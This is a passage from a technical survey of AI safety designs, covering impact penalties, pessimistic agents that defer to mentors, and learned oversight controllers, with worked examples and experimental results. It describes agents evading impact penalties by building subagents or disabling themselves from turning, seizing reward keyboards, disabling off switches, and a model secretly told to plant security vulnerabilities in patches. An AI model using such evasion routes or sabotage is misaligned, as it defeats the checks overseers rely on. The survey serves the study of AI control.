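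The scaling also weakens Turner's method of lowering λ until the agent does something useful. The method avoids catastrophe if catastrophic plans incur, say, ten times the penalty of the most impactful plan anyone would want. But the penalty at a single step is generally at most λ, however much power the agent gains. A catastrophic plan of a few steps can therefore incur ten times the penalty of a reasonable plan only if the reasonable plan's penalty is very small.

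Krakovna's other main objection is that penalizing an agent for gains in its own goal gives it no reason to avoid side effects such as breaking vases, whereas random auxiliary goals give it some. In her example, an AI designing viruses in a laboratory would be penalized for reading a biology textbook, which makes it better at the task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, which doesn't. Turner agreed that the formula was unsuitable for ordinary side effects, but he was concerned with superintelligent agents and thought a method that couldn't handle power-seeking couldn't handle both problems together.

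Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the underlying idea was clear. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips without raising the factory's capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, lengthen the working day or find better steel. He also saw no reason that limiting the agent's ability to pursue its goal would preserve people's ability to pursue theirs, unless the limit was so strong that the agent did nothing.

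The new formula doesn't solve the subagent problem either. Suppose the agent can finish a subagent in 5 turns, and the subagent then needs 9 turns to complete the task. The agent programs it to waste one turn restraining its builder if it is finished on time, and to start work at once if it is finished a turn late. The task then takes 15 turns, and is worth 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21, whether the agent keeps building or pauses for a turn. Continuing to build therefore doesn't raise V\* compared with a no-op, so it incurs no penalty, and neither does the builder's inaction afterward. Turner credited this construction to a reader called Ofer. The problem persisted through all of Turner's revisions, which he took as some evidence that it was harder than earlier ones, but he expected a better design to solve it.

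### A convergent means or a faulty measure

Armstrong thought this incentive would exist for most tasks, because an impact penalty is supposed to hinder the agent and spending a few turns neutralising it should therefore help. This resembles instrumental convergence, since evading the penalty would be useful for many goals. In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner attributed the problem to how power is measured, because the agent's formally measured power stops matching what it can actually do. He saw this as a problem with a design choice and not with specifying human values.

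The teleporter example involves both instrumental convergence and an effect of the indexical impact measure, and the test for means separates them. If the penalty is guaranteed to be zero whatever the robot does, the robot walks to the alcove itself and reaches the blue button on the third turn, for a reward of 0.73, instead of spending five turns on a second robot for 0.43. It therefore builds the second robot to avoid the penalty, so the indexical measure explains why the second robot is the one that teleports. Convergence explains why any robot teleports at all, since teleportation is useful with or without a penalty, and would be for most tasks at the far end of a long corridor.

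The same evasion is possible without a subagent. Armstrong's agent could walk down the short corridor itself if it first made itself unable to turn, since it could then never step aside onto the red button. The locked arm works the same way. In both cases the agent gains no power, so the fault in the measure can occur without instrumental convergence. Correcting the fault would be worthwhile, but the agent would still have its original reason to want the teleporter.

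### Delegation in later designs

Later work has mostly handled subagents through rules about creating them. Nayebi gives the assistant an explicit action for starting a new agent and defines that action so that the new agent inherits all five of its creator's utilities. This rule doesn't rely on the impact term. The term still offers some protection against an unconstrained subagent, because its no-op baseline holds the world fixed, so the subagent's changes count as impact even while its creator waits.

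In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) uses a different design. The agent chooses actions by how well they would serve its goal if it could refuse all corrections, and it receives a small bonus for accepting them. Hudson calls a goal *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and any agents it gives reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition assumes that the actions that create agents without such goals are known.

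Inspecting the new agent afterwards cannot always replace such a list. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi constructs an agent that misbehaves exactly when a given program halts, so an algorithm that could judge every agent would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a subagent could wait until after those steps to misbehave.

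Both designs depend on recognising delegation. A robot may assemble another from spare parts without using the official action for starting an agent. Naiff and Goel note that an agent could also get the same result by persuading a person to do the work.

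## Unprecedented events and the pessimistic agent

An impact penalty fails when the agent can act in a way the measure doesn't register, for example by building a subagent or disabling an off switch early. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no measure of impact. This *pessimistic agent* considers many theories of how the world works and judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible theory predicts. Plans that would cause something unprecedented score badly, because past experience can't rule out a disaster. The agent can also let a *mentor*, either a human or a policy known to be safe, choose the action.

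Cohen and Hutter prove two results about *unprecedented events*, events that haven't happened before in the agent's history. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take the action that makes such an event happen, and the event would be of no use to it. Nobody has to list the events in advance. But neither result rules out the agent starting something that leads to the event many steps later.

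### How the agent chooses

At each time step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its *history* is the full record of these. A *world-model* gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history and action. The gridworld agents in earlier sections could start again after each episode, but this agent cannot, and it may never be in the same situation twice.

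The agent begins with a countable set of world-models and prior weights that sum to 1. After every step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. These updated weights are the *posterior*. Cohen and Hutter assume that the set contains the true environment, μ.

The value of a policy π in world-model ν is

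V = (1 − γ) · E[r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …]

The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth exactly 1.

The designer sets the level of pessimism, β, between 0 and 1. The agent takes its most probable models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds β. If M_β is the resulting set, the agent's policy is

π_β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν^π

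The pessimistic agent finds each policy's lowest value across its set of models, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose the agent has three models, with weights 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and two plans.

| Plan | Value in model A (0.90) | Value in model B (0.08) | Value in model C (0.02) | Worst case, β = 0.95 | Worst case, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
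| New | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent that maximised its average value over the models would choose the new plan, which averages 0.87. With β = 0.95, the set needs only models A and B, and the pessimistic agent also chooses the new plan. With β = 0.99, the set must also include model C, and the pessimistic agent chooses the familiar plan, because a model's weight no longer matters once it is in the set.

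Since pessimism discourages exploration, the agent also learns from the mentor. It keeps a second set of weights over possible mentor policies and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value X that this policy would obtain in that world-model. It defers to the mentor if X exceeds Y + Z, where Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan and Z is a random positive number. For example, if Z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, an agent with X = 0.8 and Y = 0.6 would defer one time in ten.

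The agent also defers whenever Y is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the *zero condition*. They require the real rewards always to exceed some small positive number, so the zero condition arises only finitely often. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and the probability of deferring approaches 0. They give no bound on how long either takes.

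### What it means to cause an event

Cohen and Hutter define an event E as a set of histories that each end in an action. E happens at time t if the history up to and including the action at time t belongs to the set. Cohen (writing as michaelcohen, 2020) says in an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper that an action "immediately causes" E if taking it makes the history a member of E.

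This notion of causing is much simpler than Halpern and Pearl's actual causation, because it does not compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. If E is the first action after midnight, whatever the agent does at that moment causes E. The notion also does not trace an event back to earlier actions. If E is the explosion at the end of a fuse, only the action taken at the step when the fuse burns down counts as causing it.

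However, an event can include a prediction. Cohen's example is "Everyone is probably about to be dead." A history belongs to this event if its last action makes everyone's death likely, whether or not anyone has died yet.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety theorem, which Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, covers every event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The proof depends on a world-model μ_E, which the designer never has to write down. This model makes the same predictions as the true environment μ until an event E happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever.

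The agent's set of world-models contains μ_E from the beginning, because Cohen and Hutter assume that the set contains every world-model that a program can compute within the chosen limits. A program for μ_E can run μ and check after each action whether E has happened. By step t it has made t checks, so each check may use only about 1/t of the total time allowed. This is why the theorem requires E to be easy enough to recognise.

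Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c_E. The agent can't learn that E is harmless before E happens, however long it runs.

The weight of μ_E could still become very small if the weight of μ did. The true model can lose weight when improbable things happen, but the chance that its weight ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a fair market. The reciprocal of the true model's weight behaves like a share price whose expected gains and losses balance. If the price often rose by a factor of c, an investor could expect to profit by buying a share and waiting.

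The models outside M_β have a combined weight below 1 − β, so μ_E is in M_β whenever its weight is greater than 1 − β. Any plan whose next action makes E happen then has a worst-case value of 0. If some other plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If no plan does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent doesn't choose an action that makes E happen for the first time.

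Let w(μ) be the prior weight of the true model. The argument holds throughout the agent's life with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ))

The product c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. If this weight is 10⁻⁹, keeping the chance of failure to 1 per cent requires 1 − β, the share of total belief the agent can ignore, to be at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹.

More complicated events require more pessimism. A common choice of prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, so a weight of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a program of about 30 bits. A program that describes a realistic world would be far longer. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for the first N steps. If the posterior after that period serves as the new prior, the weight of μ may be large. Suppose it reaches 0.5, and recognising E adds 20 bits to the program. The weight of μ_E is then about 5 ×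 10⁻⁷, and 1 − β need only be as small as 5 × 10⁻⁹.

The designer still has to know roughly how complicated the worst events are, but the theorem requires only an upper bound. Someone who can't define "catastrophe" may still be able to say how long a program would take to recognise one.

### Change is useless

The second result concerns the agent's reasons. Cohen and Hutter call an event E *possibly instrumentally useful* if there is some continuation of the present history in which an action makes E happen and a plan that takes this action has positive value at that moment. Under a corollary headed "Change is useless", no unprecedented event of the right complexity meets this definition when the value is the agent's worst-case value. The probability is the same as in the main theorem. The proof is one line long: μ_E is in the set, and it predicts nothing but zeros from the moment E happens.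 (Strictly, the agent must evaluate the continuation using the models it takes seriously now, since μ_E could drop out after a sufficiently improbable series of events.)

Cohen's post adds that this result doesn't need the qualifier "immediately". The definition counts only what the agent can obtain after the event, so an unprecedented event is useless as a means to later reward, whether the agent caused it with its last action or with one taken a thousand steps earlier.

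Pessimism works against instrumental convergence. Suppose no one has ever disabled the agent's off switch. An ordinary agent might gain by disabling it, but for a sufficiently pessimistic agent the worst-case value of doing so is 0.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument that requires much less pessimism. In their example, people give an agent its rewards by typing them on a keyboard. The agent might consider two models, one in which reward depends on how satisfied those people are, and one in which it depends on which keys someone presses. An agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard model would have reason to seize the keyboard, and perhaps to take control of anything that might threaten its hold on it. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously would judge this plan by the satisfaction model, which predicts little reward because the plan would leave people dissatisfied.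 Cohen and Hutter present this only as motivation, and say that the argument that an agent would seize the keyboard deserves more trust than the argument that pessimism would prevent it.

The zero-reward models may also give the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things, a possibility that Cohen and Hutter don't discuss. μ_E predicts zero reward after E no matter who causes E. Suppose painters are about to paint a house red, and the agent has only ever seen it white. If the set includes a model in which all reward ends once the house is red, the agent has a reason to stop the painters. It would have to use a method with a precedent, such as hiding the brushes if the mentor once did so, because any new method has its own zero-reward model.

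### A lit fuse

Cohen and Hutter don't apply their definitions to an effect that comes long after the action that makes it inevitable. The following example applies them to such an effect, using a fuse that no one can put out.

An agent earns 0.5 per step if it leaves the fuse alone, and 1 per step from the moment it lights the fuse. After n steps the fuse sets off an explosion that destroys a building. The reward takes no account of the building and stays at 1 afterwards. Let E be the explosion, and suppose that nothing like it has ever happened. The mentor has often lit other fuses that did no harm, so lighting one is nothing new. (A model in which all reward ends after, say, the fiftieth lit fuse also exists, but we assume that its weight is too small for the set.)

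Leaving the fuse alone is worth 0.5 in both μ and μ_E. In μ, lighting it is worth 1. In μ_E, the agent receives 1 for n steps and nothing after that, which is worth

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γⁿ

This is the worst-case value of lighting the fuse. The model μ_E is in the set, as the theorem requires, but its zeros come late, so discounting gives them little weight.

| Steps until the explosion | Worst-case value of lighting, γ = 0.99 | Worst-case value of lighting, γ = 0.999 |
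|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | almost 1 | 0.993 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent leaves the fuse alone if the explosion would come within 68 steps and lights it if the explosion would come later. With γ = 0.999, the limit is 692 steps. A more patient agent has a higher limit, but it will still light the fuse if the delay is long enough. Discounted inaction rollouts have the same weakness because they also multiply an effect n steps away by γⁿ.

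Once the fuse is burning, the worst-case value of every plan falls. Ten steps before the explosion, this value is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10. If the agent draws the true model and expects the mentor to earn 1 per step, it defers with probability about 0.45 at that step. At the last step, every action completes a history in E, so every plan is worth 0. The zero condition then applies, so the mentor chooses the action at the step when the explosion happens.

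The theorem holds throughout because the mentor, not the agent, took the action that immediately caused E. The corollary also holds, because the agent collected its extra reward before the explosion and expected to gain nothing from the explosion itself. But the agent's lighting of the fuse is an actual cause of the explosion, a by-product that destroyed the building.

When the agent compares plans, it assumes that it will carry them out itself. It doesn't count on anyone taking over at the end, so it didn't plan to use the mentor as a loophole.

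The result is different if someone can pinch out the fuse. At the last step, pinching it out is worth about 0.5 even in μ_E, while letting it burn is worth 0, so the agent puts out the fuse or defers to a mentor who can. This is an advantage over the stepwise inaction baseline, under which an agent that has opened a door has no further reason to close it before the wind breaks the vase. The pessimistic agent has a reason to prevent the event until prevention is impossible, but it may not have sufficient reason to avoid reaching that point.

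Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, call such a point a *dead-end*, a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does next. They looked for dead-ends in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Their method assigns −1 to a patient's death and uses no discounting, so a dead-end has a value of exactly −1 whether death is an hour or a day away. But the method requires cases that end and records that show which endings were bad, whereas the pessimistic agent acts forever and has no examples of an unprecedented event.

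### A larger penalty for the unknown

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case with a very bad possibility. The real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It maximises ordinary expected value and hands control to a mentor whenever the value of its best plan drops to −1 or below. It also lets a mentor act at random, increasingly rare times so that it can learn what the mentor knows.

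Their safety result is that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent's own policy never makes E happen before a mentor has done so. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. The condition doesn't include the weight of the true environment, so a complicated world doesn't weaken the guarantee as it does in the 2020 theorem.

The result still concerns the action that completes E, so a burning fuse can still lead to a mentor with no good options. But the designer can now compensate for some of the delay. Let p be the probability the agent gives to receiving −L forever once the explosion has happened. If the explosion is certain to follow in n steps, lighting the fuse is worth at most

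1 − p(L + 1)γⁿ

L + 1 has to be at least 2/(pγⁿ) to bring this down to −1, at which point the agent would never choose it. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 500 steps requires an L about 150 times as large as an immediate explosion would, and a delay of 5,000 steps requires one nearly 10²² times as large. The 2020 agent can't be adjusted this way, because its worst possible reward is fixed at 0. Raising β only adds models, which help with the fuse only if one of them predicts disaster from the moment the fuse is lit.

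### Can the event be the lighting itself?

In the michaelcohen post, Cohen points out a way to cover delayed effects: taking an action that eventually causes E with probability at least p is itself an event, E\*. In the fuse example, E\* happens when the agent lights the fuse. If E\* has no precedent and the theorem covers it, there is a model in which reward stops as soon as the agent lights the fuse. The worst-case value of lighting it is then 0, however long the fuse.

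But the same remark includes a warning that E\* may lie outside the complexity class that contains E. A program can recognise an explosion by examining the history, but to recognise an action that will eventually lead to one, it must also predict what the world and the agent will do next. With ten possible observations at each step, checking every sequence over 100 steps would mean examining 10¹⁰⁰ cases. A more efficient program may examine fewer, but there is no guarantee that one exists that runs within the time limit.

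Even if E\* falls within the limit, it is usually harder to describe than E, and so requires more pessimism. If its program is 40 bits longer and the prior halves with each bit, its zero-reward model has about a trillionth of the weight of E's, and the required 1 − β drops from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻²³.

This lets the designer choose where to put the foresight. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition of an event and gives the example of an action that will probably result in an email to the White House, so the event already includes a forecast. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) allows any definition of harm in its related bound, though in its worked example, harm depends only on the state that follows an action.

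The agent can also rely on the mentor's foresight. Cohen and Hutter prove another corollary in which E is the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take. If a program can recognise such actions within the limits, then as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes one. A mentor who understands where this fuse leads would never light it. If the agent is pessimistic enough, its set includes a model in which all reward ends as soon as the agent does something this mentor never would. Lighting the fuse therefore has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent leaves it alone. But the program would have to capture the mentor's judgement about fuses, which may be as complicated as predicting the explosion. The mentor's probability of lighting the fuse would also have to be exactly zero.

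*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) bounds delayed effects directly, but for an agent that only imitates. The imitator takes the most plausible models of a human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. The paper's main safety result defines an event as a set of whole t-step histories. If the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause an explosion within t steps, the imitator's chance of causing one also has an upper bound, no matter when in that period someone lights the fuse.

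That bound is very loose unless the demonstrator would never cause the event. With two possible actions, a period of 1,000 steps, a prior weight of 0.01 on the true demonstrator, and a threshold of 0.001 for taking a model seriously, the bound drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than one in 10 to the power of several hundred thousand. The result also assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, and that the true demonstrator is among the imitator's models.

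### How long the agent defers

Cohen concedes in the post that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting for itself, and that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never do much better than a human. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah goes further, saying that the agent may always defer to the mentor and so be useless. He considers the case for pessimism similar to the case for impact measures, and thinks both leave open whether one method can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful.

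Always deferring is compatible with the proof that the probability of deferring approaches 0, because the proof covers any fixed β below 1 but doesn't establish how soon the probability falls. Each simple event can be unprecedented only once, and only finitely many events fall below any given level of complexity. After enough time, each of them has either happened or never will, and any new event is too complicated for its zero-reward model to be in the set.

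Simple unprecedented events can take extraordinarily long to run out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

For the agent with the reward of −L, there is an explicit limit. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which low value makes it hand over is at most

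L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ))

Suppose K(E) + C is 30 bits, so L is about 10⁹. With γ = 0.99 and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the true environment, the limit is about 7 × 10¹² steps, or more than 200,000 years at one step per second. The actual number may be far smaller, but the limit is proportional to L, which doubles with each additional bit of complexity in the events to be avoided.

Cohen and Hutter give an informal reason to expect more from a moderately pessimistic agent. They ask how often people overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real given what those people have seen, and tentatively answer "very often". An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns. But this agent leaves out models with a combined weight of 1 per cent and is much less pessimistic than the safety theorem required in the example above, where 1 − β had to be 10⁻¹¹.

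Pessimism also blocks unprecedented events that would be good. If no mentor can reach some superhuman level of performance, reaching it would be unprecedented, and Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent may never do so. The same would apply to a new cure for a disease.

No one can run these agents as defined. Cohen and Hutter include an algorithm that approximates the 2020 agent by considering every possible history up to a horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8⁴⁵⁹ histories, or more than 10⁴¹⁴, and the agent has to evaluate them for each model in its set. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent isn't computable, because its models include every computable environment.

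### The precedents a mentor sets

The theorem does not restrict which events the mentor can cause. In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), Cohen describes the result as covering novel events "that a mentor would never cause". If the mentor does cause one, the protection ends. Shah's example is a big red button, which the agent probably won't press unless it has seen the mentor press it.

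The protection ends once the mentor has pressed the button. μ_E then predicts a reward of 0, but the real reward is always positive, so μ_E loses all its weight at the next step. The agent has learned that one press didn't end all reward, but not whether the press did any harm that the reward leaves out.

A single precedent need not free the agent completely, since pressing the button a second time is also an event with no precedent. Ebtekar and Cohen include such repetitions in their bound. Their agent's own policy can make E happen for the nth time only if

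n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C)

where the logarithm is to base 2. If L is 1,024 times the minimum needed for the first occurrence, mentors have to cause the event 37 times before the agent can choose it. A designer can thus demand many precedents instead of one, but the larger L also lengthens the period of deferral.

A mentor who would never start a bad event may still take over after another policy has started one. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise this problem. Their guarantee depends on mentors never causing a bad event, and they write that researchers must study how feasible this is "even as each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies". It isn't feasible when every action available to the mentor completes the event, however good the mentor's character.

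They also describe a case in which the agent builds a successor that has no such restraint. The successor might then do damage while the original agent defers to a mentor, who may be powerless to stop it. Building the successor may be too complicated an event for the chosen L to cover, or it may resemble something that mentors have done before.

### How the agent differs from its mentor

Raising β far enough does not always make the agent behave just like its mentor. In one counterexample, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that, at every level of pessimism, the agent's long-run share of heads is greater than one half. With γ = 0.99, the proof guarantees a share of only about 50.07 per cent, but a statistical test can eventually detect any fixed excess.

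Cohen and Hutter imagine an observer who starts out unsure whether the coin is fair or slightly biased toward heads. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent certain of the bias. E would have only a small chance of ever happening if the mentor made every choice, but it happens with probability 1 when the agent is in charge.

This result is consistent with the main theorem, even though E is unprecedented and a short program could recognise it by counting heads. Together, the two results have a consequence that Cohen and Hutter don't spell out. If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never chooses the flip that convinces the observer. The observer is certain to be convinced, so that flip probably comes from the mentor. The agent's preference for heads brings the evidence close to the threshold, and a toss of the mentor's fair coin pushes it past.

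## Impact limits and respect for precedent in trained agents

Nobody can compute exact attainable utilities in an environment much larger than a gridworld, and no computer can run the pessimistic agent as defined. Trained agents must use estimates instead, such as a neural network's prediction of an attainable utility, a smaller model's rating of an action, or a learned imitation of a careful human. An estimate can fail where the exact quantity would not, so results about the ideal designs apply only partly to trained agents.

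### One learned auxiliary reward

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, to test whether agents avoid side effects. Each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and an agent moving around the grid can create or destroy the cells next to it. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) needed more research before anyone could use them in large environments that change on their own.

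In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, whose levels have billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds of the first AUP experiments. The agent earns reward for maintaining grey cells in marked areas or, in one task, for removing red cells. The levels also contain fragile patterns of green cells, which have no effect on the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differs from what it would have been if the agent had never acted. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

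An agent can do this damage as a by-product or as a means to an end, and the score counts both equally. Damage can be a by-product because no cell next to the agent is born or dies, so the agent can ruin a changing pattern just by walking past it. Damage is a means when the agent destroys a green cell that blocks its way in order to get through.

The random rewards of the gridworld experiments would take far too long to learn here. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to summarise each view of the game in a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, they trained another network to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain after each action. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task under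 the AUP penalty, while the weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. In the task with random new cells, the agent did part of this training on easier levels.

| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without a penalty | Reward, compared with an agent without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
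| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered, so these are real successes for a single arbitrary reward. Turner later said they showed that AUP scales "without sacrificing performance on the intended task", which is true of three of the four tasks.

A much cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its initial value, protected green cells better than AUP did in the task with red cells and the one with more green cells, though the agent earned less reward. Where yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing, which is a known weakness of using the starting state as a baseline.

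The learned penalty was also hard to tune. With λ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent was more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, although more had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain this, but they found that summarising the view in more numbers made the auxiliary reward harder to learn, which probably worsened the estimates of attainable utility.

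Most of the results come from levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when the training levels were more varied, but with every AUP setting, the agent still caused fewer than the one without a penalty. The tasks had no off switch, so they didn't test whether a learned penalty deters an agent from gaining power.

The penalty also did not include inaction rollouts. The network compared an action with a no-op at the same step, using a discount factor of 0.97, which reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 5 per cent of its value. An agent that set off slow damage would have received only a small penalty, and none if it could still have prevented the damage without reducing the auxiliary reward.

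### Overseers' scores in place of attainable utility

Overman and Bayati keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the Q-values with any scores a designer can obtain, such as a small language model's rating of how safe an action looks. Their agent chooses from a list of candidate actions the one that maximises

U(s, a) − λ_t · Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for action a in state s, q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default. The weight λ_t changes after every step:

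λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the harm (from 0 to 1) observed at step t, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. If one action in twenty is fully harmful and the rest are harmless, the weight has no net change.

This rule leads to a guarantee. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent always prefers the default. After t + 1 steps, the average harm is at most

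α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

Adding up the adjustments shows that the average harm equals α + (λ_(t+1) − λ₀)/(η(t + 1)). Once the weight reaches λ̄, the agent takes the default, which by assumption does no harm, so the weight falls. The weight therefore never exceeds λ̄ + η, and substituting this limit for λ_(t+1) gives the bound. The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one picked by an adversary.

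With the controller, the designer doesn't have to search for a safe weight, a search that worried Armstrong and Levinstein, but the controller learns from harm that has already happened. Overman and Bayati construct a case that shows how much harm this can take. Suppose a harmful action beats the default by 3 on the agent's own score, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 1 in total. The weight starts at 0 and has to reach 3. With the numbers above, the agent does harm eleven times in a row before that happens. This may be acceptable if the harm is a broken vase, but disabling an off switch even once could end the experiment. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

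The overseers have to notice some difference between the default and every other action. If the agent never scores an action more than B above the default, and the overseers' scores for every harmful action differ from their scores for the default by at least κ, a weight of B/κ is enough to prevent harm. If the overseers can barely tell sabotage from honest work, κ is tiny, the necessary weight is very large, and the agent does very little.

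Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the one that took the least effort was the default. In about half the cases, they secretly instructed the model to plant a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, all running the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

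The last column of the table gives a comparison that ignores the overseers and chooses at random between the default and the choice without a penalty. The probabilities are set so that it deploys the same share of vulnerabilities.

| Rule | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved by the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
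| Target α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The controller came close to its targets, but using the overseers' ratings solved only about one more issue in a hundred than the coin toss did. Most of the safety came from falling back on the default. The controller's advantage over a fixed coin is that it adapts. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, the rate of deployed vulnerabilities stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target.

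The secret instruction made the vulnerabilities a goal, so they were neither means nor by-products. The second test used text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which an agent might lie or steal because it helped to win. In one game, the rate of ethical violations was 21.5 per cent without a penalty and 10.9 per cent with a target of 10 per cent, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. These rates don't distinguish a lie that won a prize from an injury that served no purpose.

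The bound only partly accounts for delayed harm. If reports of harm arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/(t + 1), which becomes negligible as t grows. But someone still has to trace the harm to the action that caused it, and the agent keeps acting under the old weight until the report arrives.

The measure of harm in the MACHIAVELLI test also has a gap. It counts only violations beyond those of the least harmful option available. An agent can therefore choose a path that leads to a state with only bad options, such as lighting a fuse that no one can put out, and the measure counts no violations when the agent then takes the least bad option.

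### Staying close to an imitator

Instead of measuring effects, a designer can require an agent to act much as a trusted human would. Developers commonly do something like this when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They start from a *base model* that predicts human text, and penalise the trained model for drifting too far from it. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*

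KL(π‖β) = Σ_a π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a))

where π(a) is the agent's probability of action a and β(a) is the base model's. The unit is the *nat*. If the base model would never do something, an agent that might do it has an infinite divergence, which makes the measure attractive for safety.

However, the base model is only an imitation, and a good imitator gives some probability to behavior that its training data doesn't rule out. Suppose a shop assistant would never insult a customer, but a model trained on the assistant's conversations gives insults a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that insults one customer in a thousand then has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the assistant.

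Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit this open-mindedness on a large scale. Their imitator is an ideal one that considers every computable theory of how the human behaves and gives more weight to theories with shorter programs. Suppose an unprecedented event E has just happened. For any value v below the best that the agent could attain under its objective U, there is a policy worth more than v whose total divergence from the imitator is, in bits, at most

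d + K(U) + K(E) + K(x)

K is the length of the shortest program that computes the objective, recognises the event, or outputs the number x. Here x is v multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. The limit covers the agent's whole remaining life, however long that is.

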